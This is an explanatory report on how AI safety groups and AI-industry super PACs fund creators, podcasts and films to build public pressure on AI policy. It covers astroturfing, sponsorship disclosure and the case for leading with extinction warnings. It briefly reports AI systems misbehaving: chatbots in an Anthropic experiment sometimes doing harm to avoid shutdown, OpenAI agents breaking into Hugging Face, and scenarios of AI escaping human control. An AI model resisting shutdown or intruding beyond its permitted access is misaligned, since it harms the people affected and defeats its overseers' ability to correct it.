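# Using media platforms and influencers to build public pressure on AI policy

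## How online audiences become political pressure

Creators, whom journalists often call influencers, have built online audiences with videos, posts or podcasts. Since about 2023, groups that warn about artificial intelligence (AI), groups funded by AI companies, and commentators with no sponsor have used YouTube, TikTok, podcasts and newsletters to change what the public thinks about AI. Some of this material is sponsored content, meaning someone other than the creator paid for it, whether or not the audience knows. Some of it includes a call to action, a request that viewers do something specific, such as write to a lawmaker. The organisers hope that if enough people do so, the law will change.

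### The policies in dispute

Much of the argument concerns binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. One example is Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill that would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

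Other campaigners want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills to do this in the United States and the United Kingdom. The US bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also pause work on advanced models until a new federal department had set safety rules (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Neither chamber of Congress has passed it, and Sanders intends to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

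There is also a fight over preemption, which is whether a federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing certain obligations on AI developers. One of its two sponsors now proposes letting stricter state laws stand, a change that Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes as a setback for the technology industry.

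### The camps

People who want a halt generally put extinction risk first, meaning the possibility that AI kills all humans. Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, a British nonprofit that sponsors creators. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

A larger and looser set of people would let development continue under binding rules. Some of them worry about catastrophe, and others mainly about privacy, fraud or children's safety. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 2026 debate in which Doug Fiefia, the Republican author of the Utah bill, wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks and leave deepfakes and fraud to the states. Alan Butler, who runs a privacy group, wanted Congress to match the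 strongest protections any state has adopted.

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, spoke for the technology industry in the same debate. He argued that companies need one consistent national standard because conflicting state rules fall hardest on small businesses. Industry-backed super PACs, including Leading the Future, make a similar case in elections. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. Several of these committees call AI safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The companies' own positions are harder to classify. OpenAI has proposed limits on the intelligence of AI models that would rise as safety methods improve. It therefore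 supports some rules, though TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that its proposal falls well short of Sanders's permanent ban.

Some critics think that warnings about extinction distract from harms AI is already causing. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, made a related complaint to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Hickok thinks the money pouring into both sides has polarised policymakers just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. This criticism applies to the industry's spending as much as to the safety movement's.

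These camps overlap. Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Sanders all endorsed a declaration of AI policy priorities that included keeping humans in charge, and not all its signatories share the safety movement's worst fears.

### From persuading officials to persuading the public

A group that wants to change a law can lobby officials directly through private meetings, seats on advisory boards, and testimony at hearings. Political scientists call this inside lobbying. Outside lobbying works through public opinion, by appealing to the people who elect those officials. Tresch (2021), in *Outside Lobbying*, explains that a group going public tries to draw attention to its issue and to show policymakers that citizens care enough to vote on it. A press release requires nothing of those citizens, signing a petition takes a minute, and joining a strike or demonstration demands much more.

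The research that Tresch reviews finds that most groups combine inside lobbying, which targets officials directly, with outside lobbying, which works through public pressure. Scholars had long regarded outside lobbying as a fallback for groups that officials would not meet. Groups that speak for a broad cause lobby officials less than business groups do. They tend to have worse access, and they have more volunteers than technical expertise to offer. A group's goals may also affect its choice. *Lobbying, inside and out* models a politician deciding how far a reform should go while one group defends the status quo and another pushes for change. In the model, spending on inside lobbying is associated with compromise, and spending on outside lobbying with comprehensive reform. By that logic, a group that wants to ban a technology has more reason to go public than one that wants to soften a clause.

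AI safety groups started with elite institutions rather than the public, and the technology donors who backed them focused there for about a decade. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, these donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars, through grants and nonprofits, to convince such institutions that extinction risk deserved serious attention. The money helped create a supply of people who found work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Little of this was lobbying in the strict sense, but like inside lobbying, it aimed to reach the few people who make decisions.

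The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in 2026 that part of the movement had recently turned to the general public. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research to study how AI can evade human control, came to think that the field now had plenty of research but lacked people to explain it. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, began funding video projects. This shift came partly because discontent with AI companies had spread across both parties, giving advocates a new audience.

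Tresch notes a long-standing warning in the literature that groups may damage their access to officials when they also campaign against them in public. Hickok said that policymakers now see AI safety as something either to embrace or to push back against. This polarisation suggests that AI safety groups may already be damaging their access.

### Why campaigns use creators

In an August 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 21% of US adults said they regularly get news from news influencers, the same share as in 2024. The share was 38% among adults under 30 and 8% among those 65 and over, and it hardly differed between Republicans and Democrats. These figures probably understate the reach of creators in general, because Pew's *News Influencers Fact Sheet* (2025) defines news influencers as people with a large following who often post about news or about political or social issues. That definition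 might exclude a science channel or a book reviewer, and AI safety groups have recruited both kinds of creator.

The platforms where creators work have become more important to their users. In June 2026, 58% of adults called social media an important way to keep up with the news, up from 43% in 2022, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing Share of Americans Say Social Media Is an Important News Source* (2026). The change is steeper among young adults. *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (Matsa, 2026) put the share of adults under 30 who regularly get news on the platform at 39%, up from 9% in 2020.

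Of the people who regularly get news from influencers, 69% mostly come across it by chance. A campaign can therefore use influencers to reach people who would never look up AI policy. Newspaper articles and think-tank reports seldom reach them.

Audiences also feel that they know creators. Researchers call this a parasocial relationship, a lasting emotional connection to a media figure who does not return it. The idea dates from a 1956 essay by Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl on radio and television personalities. AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction* gives the example of a viewer who talks back to a news anchor on the screen, misses the anchor on holidays and trusts the anchor's account of events over a stranger's. Only 23% of people who get news from influencers told Pew Research Center that a feeling of connection was a major reason for it, while 49% named authenticity, the sense that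 influencers are being their true selves. People may not recognise or admit the attachment, so the low figure is weak evidence that it is rare.

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized experiment, run in real conditions, with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45. The researchers encouraged some participants to follow progressive-minded creators who mostly discussed politics, and others to follow progressive-minded creators who rarely did. Both groups moved to the left on policy by similar amounts. Since the mostly apolitical creators had published far fewer political videos, each of those videos probably had more effect. Participants also rated the mostly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy. This gives an AI campaign a reason to approach a popular science presenter before a political commentator.

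### Grassroots campaigns and astroturfing

In a grassroots campaign, many ordinary people press policymakers, usually with an organisation's help. Astroturfing means making a paid or centrally directed campaign look like spontaneous public support. The word comes from a brand of synthetic grass. In 1985, Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas reportedly received many letters against a tax on alcohol and remarked that a Texan can tell grass roots from Astroturf.

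A campaign that has an organisation's help becomes deceptive when it hides that help. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) describes participants who pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) offers a test with two requirements, that the sponsor is open about its role and that the participants are who they appear to be. Friends of Glass failed the first. It presented itself as a movement of European citizens who preferred glass bottles, and real citizens did join it, but a public relations agency ran it for the bottle manufacturers and did not make that plain. Tweets against unionisation at Amazon failed the second, because the employees who supposedly wrote them were not genuine, although everyone could see that the company stood to gain.

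By this test, someone who watches a video and then writes to their own legislator is a genuine participant, whoever paid for the video. The campaign is grassroots if the sponsor disclosed the payment, however much professionals planned it, but resembles Friends of Glass if the sponsor hid it. Paid creators are harder to classify. Alloing and colleagues count people who take money to participate as inauthentic, but Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley observe in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (2026) that payment and sincere belief often go together. They also warn that clients can hire groups of influencers to make a topic look popular.

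Deceptive campaigns hurt honest ones. *Poisoning the Well* reports two survey experiments in which participants were told that a local advocacy organisation was secretly a front for a corporation or a think tank. This lowered trust in advocacy groups overall, including those that had done nothing wrong.

### From a video to a law

For a video to change a law, a whole chain of events has to hold:

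1. Someone funds or makes the content.
2. A platform distributes it.
3. Viewers change their minds, or come to care more about something they already believed.
4. Some of them act.
5. Policymakers notice, and take the action as a sign of what their constituents want.
6. Policy changes.

Publishing videos does not guarantee an audience. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million. Presentation also affects how many people watch. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a video about an Anthropic experiment flopped until Spartz replaced the word "blackmail" in the title with "murder". It then reached 10 million views.

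People may watch a video about AI risk without being persuaded. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode that ControlAI sponsored, still leans towards thinking it silly that AI would kill us. How much persuasion a campaign needs depends on what it asks for. In *Outside Lobbying* (1998), the political scientist Ken Kollman found that groups mostly use public pressure campaigns to exploit opinions that the public already holds. Campaigners for government rules on AI can do that, because most Americans already favour such rules. Campaigners who focus on extinction have more persuading to do, because the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked that risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI.

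Persuaded viewers may also do nothing. In Chmel and colleagues' experiment, creators shifted opinions but had no detectable effect on voter registration, turnout or protest attendance. Turnout in 2024 was unusually high, which left less room for an effect. *Social media influencers can increase collective political beliefs and actions* (Merz and von Sikorski, 2025) did find that influencers' messages strengthened people's intentions to act politically, most of all among followers with strong parasocial ties. Intending to act takes less effort than acting, so both findings can be true.

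Letters can also have little effect. Bentsen received many and dismissed them as manufactured. Even sincere messages are spread thinly across a country. Suppose each of those 1.6 million views came from a different American, and the action rate, the share of people who receive a call to action and carry it out, was one in a thousand. That would produce 1,600 messages, fewer than four for each of the 435 members of the House of Representatives.

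Even lawmakers who agree with a campaign may lack the power to deliver what it wants. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, but the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Inside lobbying can also fail to persuade the executive. Schruers's trade association asked the governor of Connecticut to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but the governor signed it.

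Policy can also change for reasons unrelated to a campaign. In November 2026, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. The same month, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Creators' videos may have contributed to both, as may the data centres themselves, but neither the caucus nor the poll shows how much each contributed.

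## How creators and AI safety groups warn the public about AI

Warnings about AI reach the public through channels that cover little besides AI, celebrities who have taken up the subject, and films. AI safety groups support much of this work by training creators, paying for videos and offering experts for interviews. But one of the most widely seen warnings of 2026 was a researcher's resignation post.

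### Specialist channels

Mox, a San Francisco workspace that pitched a fellowship for video makers in 2025, calls Robert Miles the original AI safety YouTuber and credits him with inspiring dozens of career changes. Newer creators also want to reach people who will never work in AI safety.

Rational Animations makes animated explainers. Drew Spartz's channel, Species, has more than 300,000 subscribers and has moved from industry news towards stories, some about how superhuman AI could take over the world. AI in Context belongs to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice. Its first long video, in 2025, retold *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might slip out of human control within a few years. The team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but the video had 8.9 million by the end of the year. They attribute this partly to cinematic lighting and sets and partly to having a story to tell.

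On the show *Doom Debates*, Liron Shapira asks guests for their "P(doom)", the probability they put on AI ending in catastrophe, and then disputes the answer. Some guests think the danger is exaggerated. In March 2026, a caller to the live episode *Liron’s 700% Productivity Increase, Bernie & AOC’s Datacenter Ban* predicted that superintelligence would arrive but not matter for decades. Donors help pay for the show. In a July 2026 livestream, *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*, Shapira asked for tax-deductible donations, which pass through a nonprofit called Manifund.

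### Established figures

In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about AI for many years, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title states their argument, which made them easy to book for interviews.

A long interview gives a guest room to explain his reasoning step by step, as Mounk let Soares do in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. Soares explained that engineers do not write a modern AI line by line. They run a process that adjusts a vast quantity of numbers to produce a machine that can hold a conversation. They don't quite know how it does so, and if it then threatens someone, there is no faulty line of code to correct.

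Hank Green also interviewed Soares, on his personal YouTube channel and without a sponsor. fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025) accuses Green of gushing but admits that he kept asking questions Soares did not seem to like. The essay is by a critic who thinks extinction talk serves the AI companies.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, credits the book with convincing Representative Greg Casar, who joined Bernie Sanders in proposing to ban superintelligence. Mowshowitz shares the authors' fears and is glad to report this, so he may be biased, but Casar's bill is consistent with his account.

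Sanders, who has his own audience, appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research. He also mixes warnings about extinction with more familiar worries. In a clip calling for a moratorium on data centres, he named personal wellbeing and the environment before "our very survival".

Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck endorsed a declaration calling for accountability for AI companies, as did Sanders, Ralph Nader, labour unions and a conservative think tank. Bannon and Beck's support is useful to organisers because they can reach conservatives who would never watch Sanders, and Ben Cumming, the Future of Life Institute's head of communications, makes a point of naming all four men together. Signing the declaration shows that someone distrusts the industry, but it is much weaker evidence that they are telling their audience to expect extinction.

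### Film

Ladish appears prominently in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superhuman AI. The trailer had 5.8 million YouTube views by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Many of those viewers may never have seen the film, so the figure is a better measure of interest in the subject than of the film's audience.

Funders are also looking at formats other than documentaries. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant to engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media. A reality-TV producer who joined a training programme for creators in September 2026 planned to launch *10 Humans vs AI* there, a show meant as mainstream entertainment for Generation Z.

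### Training and funding creators

Mox called its proposed fellowship "an opportunity for attention arbitrage" because it calculated that AI safety videos got far more viewing time per dollar than most awareness campaigns. It wanted to pay twenty fellows for three months. The Frame Fellowship, which opened in San Francisco in January 2026 with Mox among its organisers, took 11 people for eight weeks. *The Frame Fellowship*, its call for applicants, offered flights, housing, meals, a stipend, production costs and coaching from Miles and the AI in Context team. A fellow's fundraising page on Manifund names ControlAI as a partner.

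Frame required fellows to devote 60% of their output during those eight weeks to AI's effects on society. Posts about workplace automation counted as well as posts about catastrophe, so a fellow could meet the quota without mentioning extinction. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly covers AI and jobs. About 70% of her audience are women, and she thinks they might not otherwise hear from people in AI safety.

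*The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, a post by one of Frame's founders, reports that the fellows published more than 260 pieces and drew an estimated seven million views, or about 27,000 per piece. The founder also says 60% of fellows went on to funding, contracts or partnerships with groups including the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation. Frame therefore supplies sponsors with creators who already know the subject and the people working on it.

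The second cohort was more experienced. *Meet the Fellows* lists 14 people, including a former CNBC correspondent, a BBC and CNN video journalist and a director of advertisements for Nike. Their ten-week programme ended on 15 November 2026. Frame matched several of them with organisations. One fellow was to turn the Center for AI Safety's research into videos, and another was to make investigative films with The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies.

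In July 2026, nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, spent a month at a Berkeley conference centre for a bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us. MIRI paid part of the cost. Participants lived there rent-free and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, the organisers worked hard to persuade participants that their videos didn't have to be about AI. One organiser, Ronny Fernandez, feared that the programme would otherwise become an indoctrination camp. The organisers also had a long-term plan to befriend people who might become famous. A MIRI employee known as keltan told Transformer, "If we ever need to call on them, then we can."

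The Future of Life Institute's media accelerator gives money to creators who apply with an idea. By April 2026, it had funded 30 projects in about a year. Its planned budget, according to the application form, is $100,000 a month. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* lists projects the program might fund, including a daily TikTok news account, a podcast series, or a few videos about AI and employment on an existing education channel. The program prefers creators who will keep returning to the subject. In September 2026, its priority topics were the race to replace people with AI, harms and incidents that advanced AI has already caused, and the loss of human control.

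The institute has spent more on a campaign called Protect What's Human. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (roughly, "Who is making us anxious about AI?"), a 2026 Chinese commentary, puts the advertising spending at $8 million. Some of the advertisements show mothers talking about a child's suicide. People First, the public relations firm running the campaign, has also posted a recruitment page for creators who are builders, teachers, parents, musicians or veterans. Huxiu's author thinks both sides of the AI debate manufacture emotion, and sees the recruitment page as an instance of this.

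ControlAI (2026) reports 14 videos with creators who together have more than 20 million subscribers, in results covering December 2024 to January 2026. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour describe the 14 collaborations as a mix of paid and free in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, and name Green and Rational Animations among the partners.

### Who writes the script, and what viewers learn about the sponsor

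*RA x ControlAI video*, the post that accompanied a Rational Animations video sponsored by ControlAI, credits the script to Arthur Frost, a writer for the channel, and Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive. They adapted it from *The Compendium*, a long online argument that AI could cause extinction, and ControlAI gave several rounds of extensive feedback. At the end of the video, after making the argument, the narrator thanks ControlAI and tells viewers that its support made the video possible. The narrator adds that the subject had always mattered to the channel, and its earlier videos support that claim.

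In the SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored, Green read out a 2023 statement, signed by AI researchers and company heads, that calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority. According to fromjason.xyz, he left out the word "extinction". The video's description also left it out and linked to ControlAI's website, where the word appeared three times. Fromjason.xyz suggests this was a plan to worry people just enough that they would click. But ControlAI wants the word used everywhere, so SciShow may have had the final say and preferred milder wording.

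Green has been open about doubting that AI would kill us. In a statement The Philadelphia Inquirer published, he attributed his doubts partly to being an optimist. He said he wanted his viewers to hear a range of opinions, and pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype as well as with Sanders and Soares. Viewers who saw only the SciShow episode would have heard a narrower range.

The essay's better objection is that the whole episode was an advertisement, whereas a company that sponsors a YouTube video usually gets a short advertisement inside something the creator would have made anyway. The essay is less convincing when it quotes Carl Brown, who runs the channel Internet of Bugs and turned against ControlAI after the group approached him. Brown thinks ControlAI acts like a propaganda arm of the AI industry, which is hard to reconcile with its campaign to outlaw what the leading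 companies are trying to build. The essay also says that the 2023 statement was not the one backed by Nobel laureates, but two laureates, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, signed it.

Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist with a popular YouTube channel, described a much more tightly controlled arrangement in September 2026. According to Huxiu, an agency offered her a high fee to warn that AI was about to destroy humanity. It had already chosen the papers she would cite and how frightened she should look. She refused. The agency would not name its client, so the offer cannot be attributed to any particular group.

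The Future of Life Institute influences content mostly by choosing what to fund, since applicants bring their own ideas. It requires them to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform", so creators largely decide how to do so. Staff jobs can be simpler to disclose. Woodhouse opened *Guess Who Doesn’t Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?*, the post about his first video for The Midas Project, by saying that his job there was making YouTube videos.

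Favours between friends are harder to label than paid promotion. If someone from the Berkeley bootcamp becomes famous and speaks up about AI in two years because keltan asked, there may be no payment to disclose, even though a month of free housing helped make the favour possible.

Sponsors also differ in what they want viewers to do. The Rational Animations script directs viewers to ControlAI's website to join the movement. ControlAI thinks supporters help most by emailing and calling lawmakers, so it built a tool for doing so. After two successful videos, the AI in Context team wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but was still unsure what to ask them to do. The notes to Shapira's *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, a December 2026 episode of *Doom Debates*, link to donation pages for the show and for PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development.

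### Reach, and the rewards for drama

The figures below explain why ControlAI pays creators instead of relying on its own channel.

| What people watched | Views |
|---|---|
| Everything on ControlAI's YouTube channel, 2025 to April 2026 | Just over 8,000 |
| One paid collaboration with a creator, 2025 | 1.6 million |
| The sponsored SciShow episode | 1.8 million |
| AI in Context's video about *AI 2027*, by the end of 2025 | 8.9 million |
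| Spartz's video about an Anthropic experiment | 10 million |

A single collaboration brought ControlAI about 200 times as many views as its whole channel. Most of that difference comes from the audiences the creators already had. ControlAI paid to reach SciShow's existing viewers, for example. AI in Context had no such audience at first, although 80,000 Hours sent its newsletter to 500,000 people.

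Even a channel with subscribers depends on how it presents a video, as Spartz found when a title changed from "blackmail" to "murder". The video covered an experiment in which Anthropic put chatbots in invented situations to see whether they would do harm to avoid being shut down, and sometimes they did. The word "murder" came from a detail Spartz found deep in Anthropic's paper.

YouTube tends to recommend videos that people click on and keep watching, so a stronger word in the title can determine how many people it offers the video to. Spartz's story is one creator's account of one video, and other things may have changed at the same time, but it fits what other video makers report. The AI in Context team used a YouTube feature that tests rival titles and thumbnails, and considered this crucial to its first success. The team also found that lurid wording did not always do better, and doubted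 that phrases like "dark reign" helped.

Creators consider drama when choosing subjects as well as titles. Spartz stopped covering industry developments because, he said, stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Ladish talked to strangers in bars and airports and found that the field's technical vocabulary didn't interest them, but "I think we might all die" got their attention. Creators who prefer to qualify their claims carefully have to compete with such messages.

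### Whether to lead with extinction

ControlAI's early campaigns included one against deepfakes, but since the end of 2024 it has campaigned only on the risk that AI causes human extinction. Miotti and colleagues say they would count it as a failure if staff spent time promoting concern about job losses or autonomous weapons.

Miotti and colleagues' main reason is that they think a vague dislike of AI would produce weak laws. A ban on superintelligence would require governments to slow AI progress, give up economic and military advantages, and put pressure on countries that refused to join, so officials would look for half-measures. They think only people who believe that human survival depends on the ban would resist these. They offer the environmental movement as a warning. In their view, it took in anyone with warm feelings about nature and ended up opposing nuclear power, which would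 have helped with climate change.

They also think it is easier to persuade people of the message than is generally supposed. Most lawmakers they meet have never heard anyone explain the risk, and a single honest conversation is often enough to convince them. Since almost nobody wants to die, they expect less organised resistance than a campaign on abortion or drugs would meet.

These last arguments are weaker. A lawmaker who has agreed to a meeting will listen for longer than someone scrolling through TikTok, so success in meetings is weak evidence that the message will succeed on TikTok. A shared wish to survive also doesn't produce agreement if people disagree about whether AI threatens survival. The industry's super PACs already oppose this message, although their backers would say that they want to survive too.

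Those who prefer to warn about nearer harms can point to the Seismic Foundation's finding that extinction ranks last among the public's worries, behind jobs and human relationships. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British research group, published a randomised trial in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. People may respond differently to a gripping video than to a text in a study, and Americans may respond differently from Britons. Still, the gap is very large, and a pressure campaign needs people who are willing to act.

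Immediate harms such as job loss can also draw in people who later think about larger ones. Sophie and Jess, two Hollywood producers who lost their jobs early in the AI boom, started a podcast called *Artificial Insanity*. They have 30,000 followers across their accounts and have turned down AI sponsors. Their most viewed clip in Shapira's notes, about a protest against AI at an animation festival, had two million views. By December they were discussing the end of the world on *Doom Debates*, where Sophie said she expected AI to kill people but not everyone.

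Some critics object to extinction warnings altogether. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that such predictions attract press and impress investors, while the greater threat comes from the companies and the damage they do to the environment. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most experts find no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger. Both claims can be true, because a researcher may take a one-in-ten risk seriously and still think a video exaggerates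 how soon it will arrive.

There is less support for the criticism that warnings about extinction distract people from AI's other harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and found that reading about existential risk made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. However, newspapers and legislatures have limited time and could still focus on one and neglect the other.

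The groups disagree largely because they want different things from government. A parent angry about chatbots may be satisfied by a child safety law that leaves superintelligence research alone, which is what ControlAI fears. But that parent is already an ally for a group that wants companies to report incidents or accept liability. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned on both concerns, with advertisements about children and grants for videos about losing control of AI.

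### A warning from inside the industry

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows that the post had 24.1 million views about two days later. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so the number is not comparable with YouTube views, but the story also dominated headlines and cable news.

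Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026). Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, had planned to meet one representative. He said about six members came by and asked how much time was left.

AI's importance to voters also rose as much in one week that autumn as in the whole previous year, according to polling by David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, that Mowshowitz reproduces. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, so Coxon was addressing people who had recently seen AI misbehave. His experience suggests that a warning about extinction can spread very widely when it comes from someone who has just quit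 over that risk and so has credibility that sponsors cannot easily buy.

Technology journalists were less impressed. In another article, Fortune (2026) quotes Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" because he gave no specific examples of negligence that anyone could correct, and who expected bad policy to follow. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News similarly said that Coxon had revealed nothing about company practices that was not already public. Coxon's main call to action was for other AI researchers, so the millions of other people who saw the post had little they could do in response.

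A campaign against the warnings followed, with accounts on X claiming that former employees and safety groups were running a paid influence operation. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups did much to spread this claim, and had their own reasons for wanting AI left unregulated. Johnston founded The Midas Project, so he has a stake in the dispute. He nonetheless accepts that many well-funded groups are working hard to draw public attention to AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

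## How industry-backed groups pay creators

Industry money often passes through several organizations before it reaches a creator. Donors give to a super PAC, which funds a nonprofit. The nonprofit hires marketing agencies to approach creators. A super PAC has to name its donors, and anyone can see the creator's post, but much less is public about the steps in between.

### From donors to a nonprofit

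The biggest AI super PAC network is Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with plans for $100 million. Its first backers included OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back.

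Federal Election Commission (FEC) records show that Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025, according to Gizmodo. The group had said the couple would give another $25 million in early 2026, but the money never arrived. In June, Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the group had become such a distraction for them, as Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Andreessen Horowitz has given $50 million.

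Estimates of the total differ, partly because some include commitments as well as contributions. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put it at $125 million in September 2026. *The Influence Machine* gives more than $140 million, but that includes commitments, which can fall through, as the Brockmans' missing $25 million shows. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives over $180 million, but that covers AI companies and their leaders in general, including Anthropic, which backs a rival network that favours stricter rules.

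Leading the Future planned election ads that would seldom mention AI. It copied this approach from the cryptocurrency industry, whose 2024 ads focused on issues voters already cared about. Leading the Future's ads would cover subjects such as the economy and immigration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The group left the public argument about AI policy to an offshoot, Build American AI.

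Build American AI is a dark-money group, a nonprofit that spends on politics without having to name its donors. Before its launch, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the group would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring, mainly to promote federal rather than state regulation. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reported that the group had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025. If Build American AI carried out its plan, nearly all the money must have come after 2025 or from other donors.

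Even the super PAC Leading the Future's own spending can be hard to follow. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a finding by The Intercept that the group sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Build American AI spent some of its early money on finding supporters. In March 2026, it was advertising a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates. Transformer found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on Google and Meta ads to collect sign-ups, or about a dollar per name. Some of the ads called on Congress to act now, which might appeal to someone who wants tougher rules. But the letter the group drafted for supporters to send asked legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Many people on the list are probably real, but submitting an email address shows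 little about how much they care.

Transformer compares the list to Stand With Crypto, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created. Stand With Crypto could point to ordinary people who wanted light regulation, so politicians found it harder to dismiss the industry's demands as those of a few executives. A creator with no obvious connection to the AI industry can help it in the same way.

### Lifestyle posts and a script about China

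In May 2026, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI was paying for a social media campaign. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* (roughly, "An American nonprofit paid for a pro-AI social media campaign") describes two phases.

In the first phase, lifestyle creators praised American innovation. One of them, Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, posted on 1 April that the country had to invest in American technology to keep its lead and create jobs. The post carried an advertising label that did not name the advertiser. When The Insider looked later, the caption had a new line about being proud to work with Build American AI. Early viewers could therefore tell that the post was paid for, but not that its sponsor was connected to the AI industry.

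In the second phase, marketing agencies offered creators $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. *The Influence Machine* describes a suggested script in which the creator claims to have just found out that China is trying very hard to overtake the United States. The creator then worries that China will get their children's personal data and take American jobs, and ends with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" *The Influence Machine* also reports that the campaign chose creators with left-of-centre audiences, particularly women who post about lifestyle and family.

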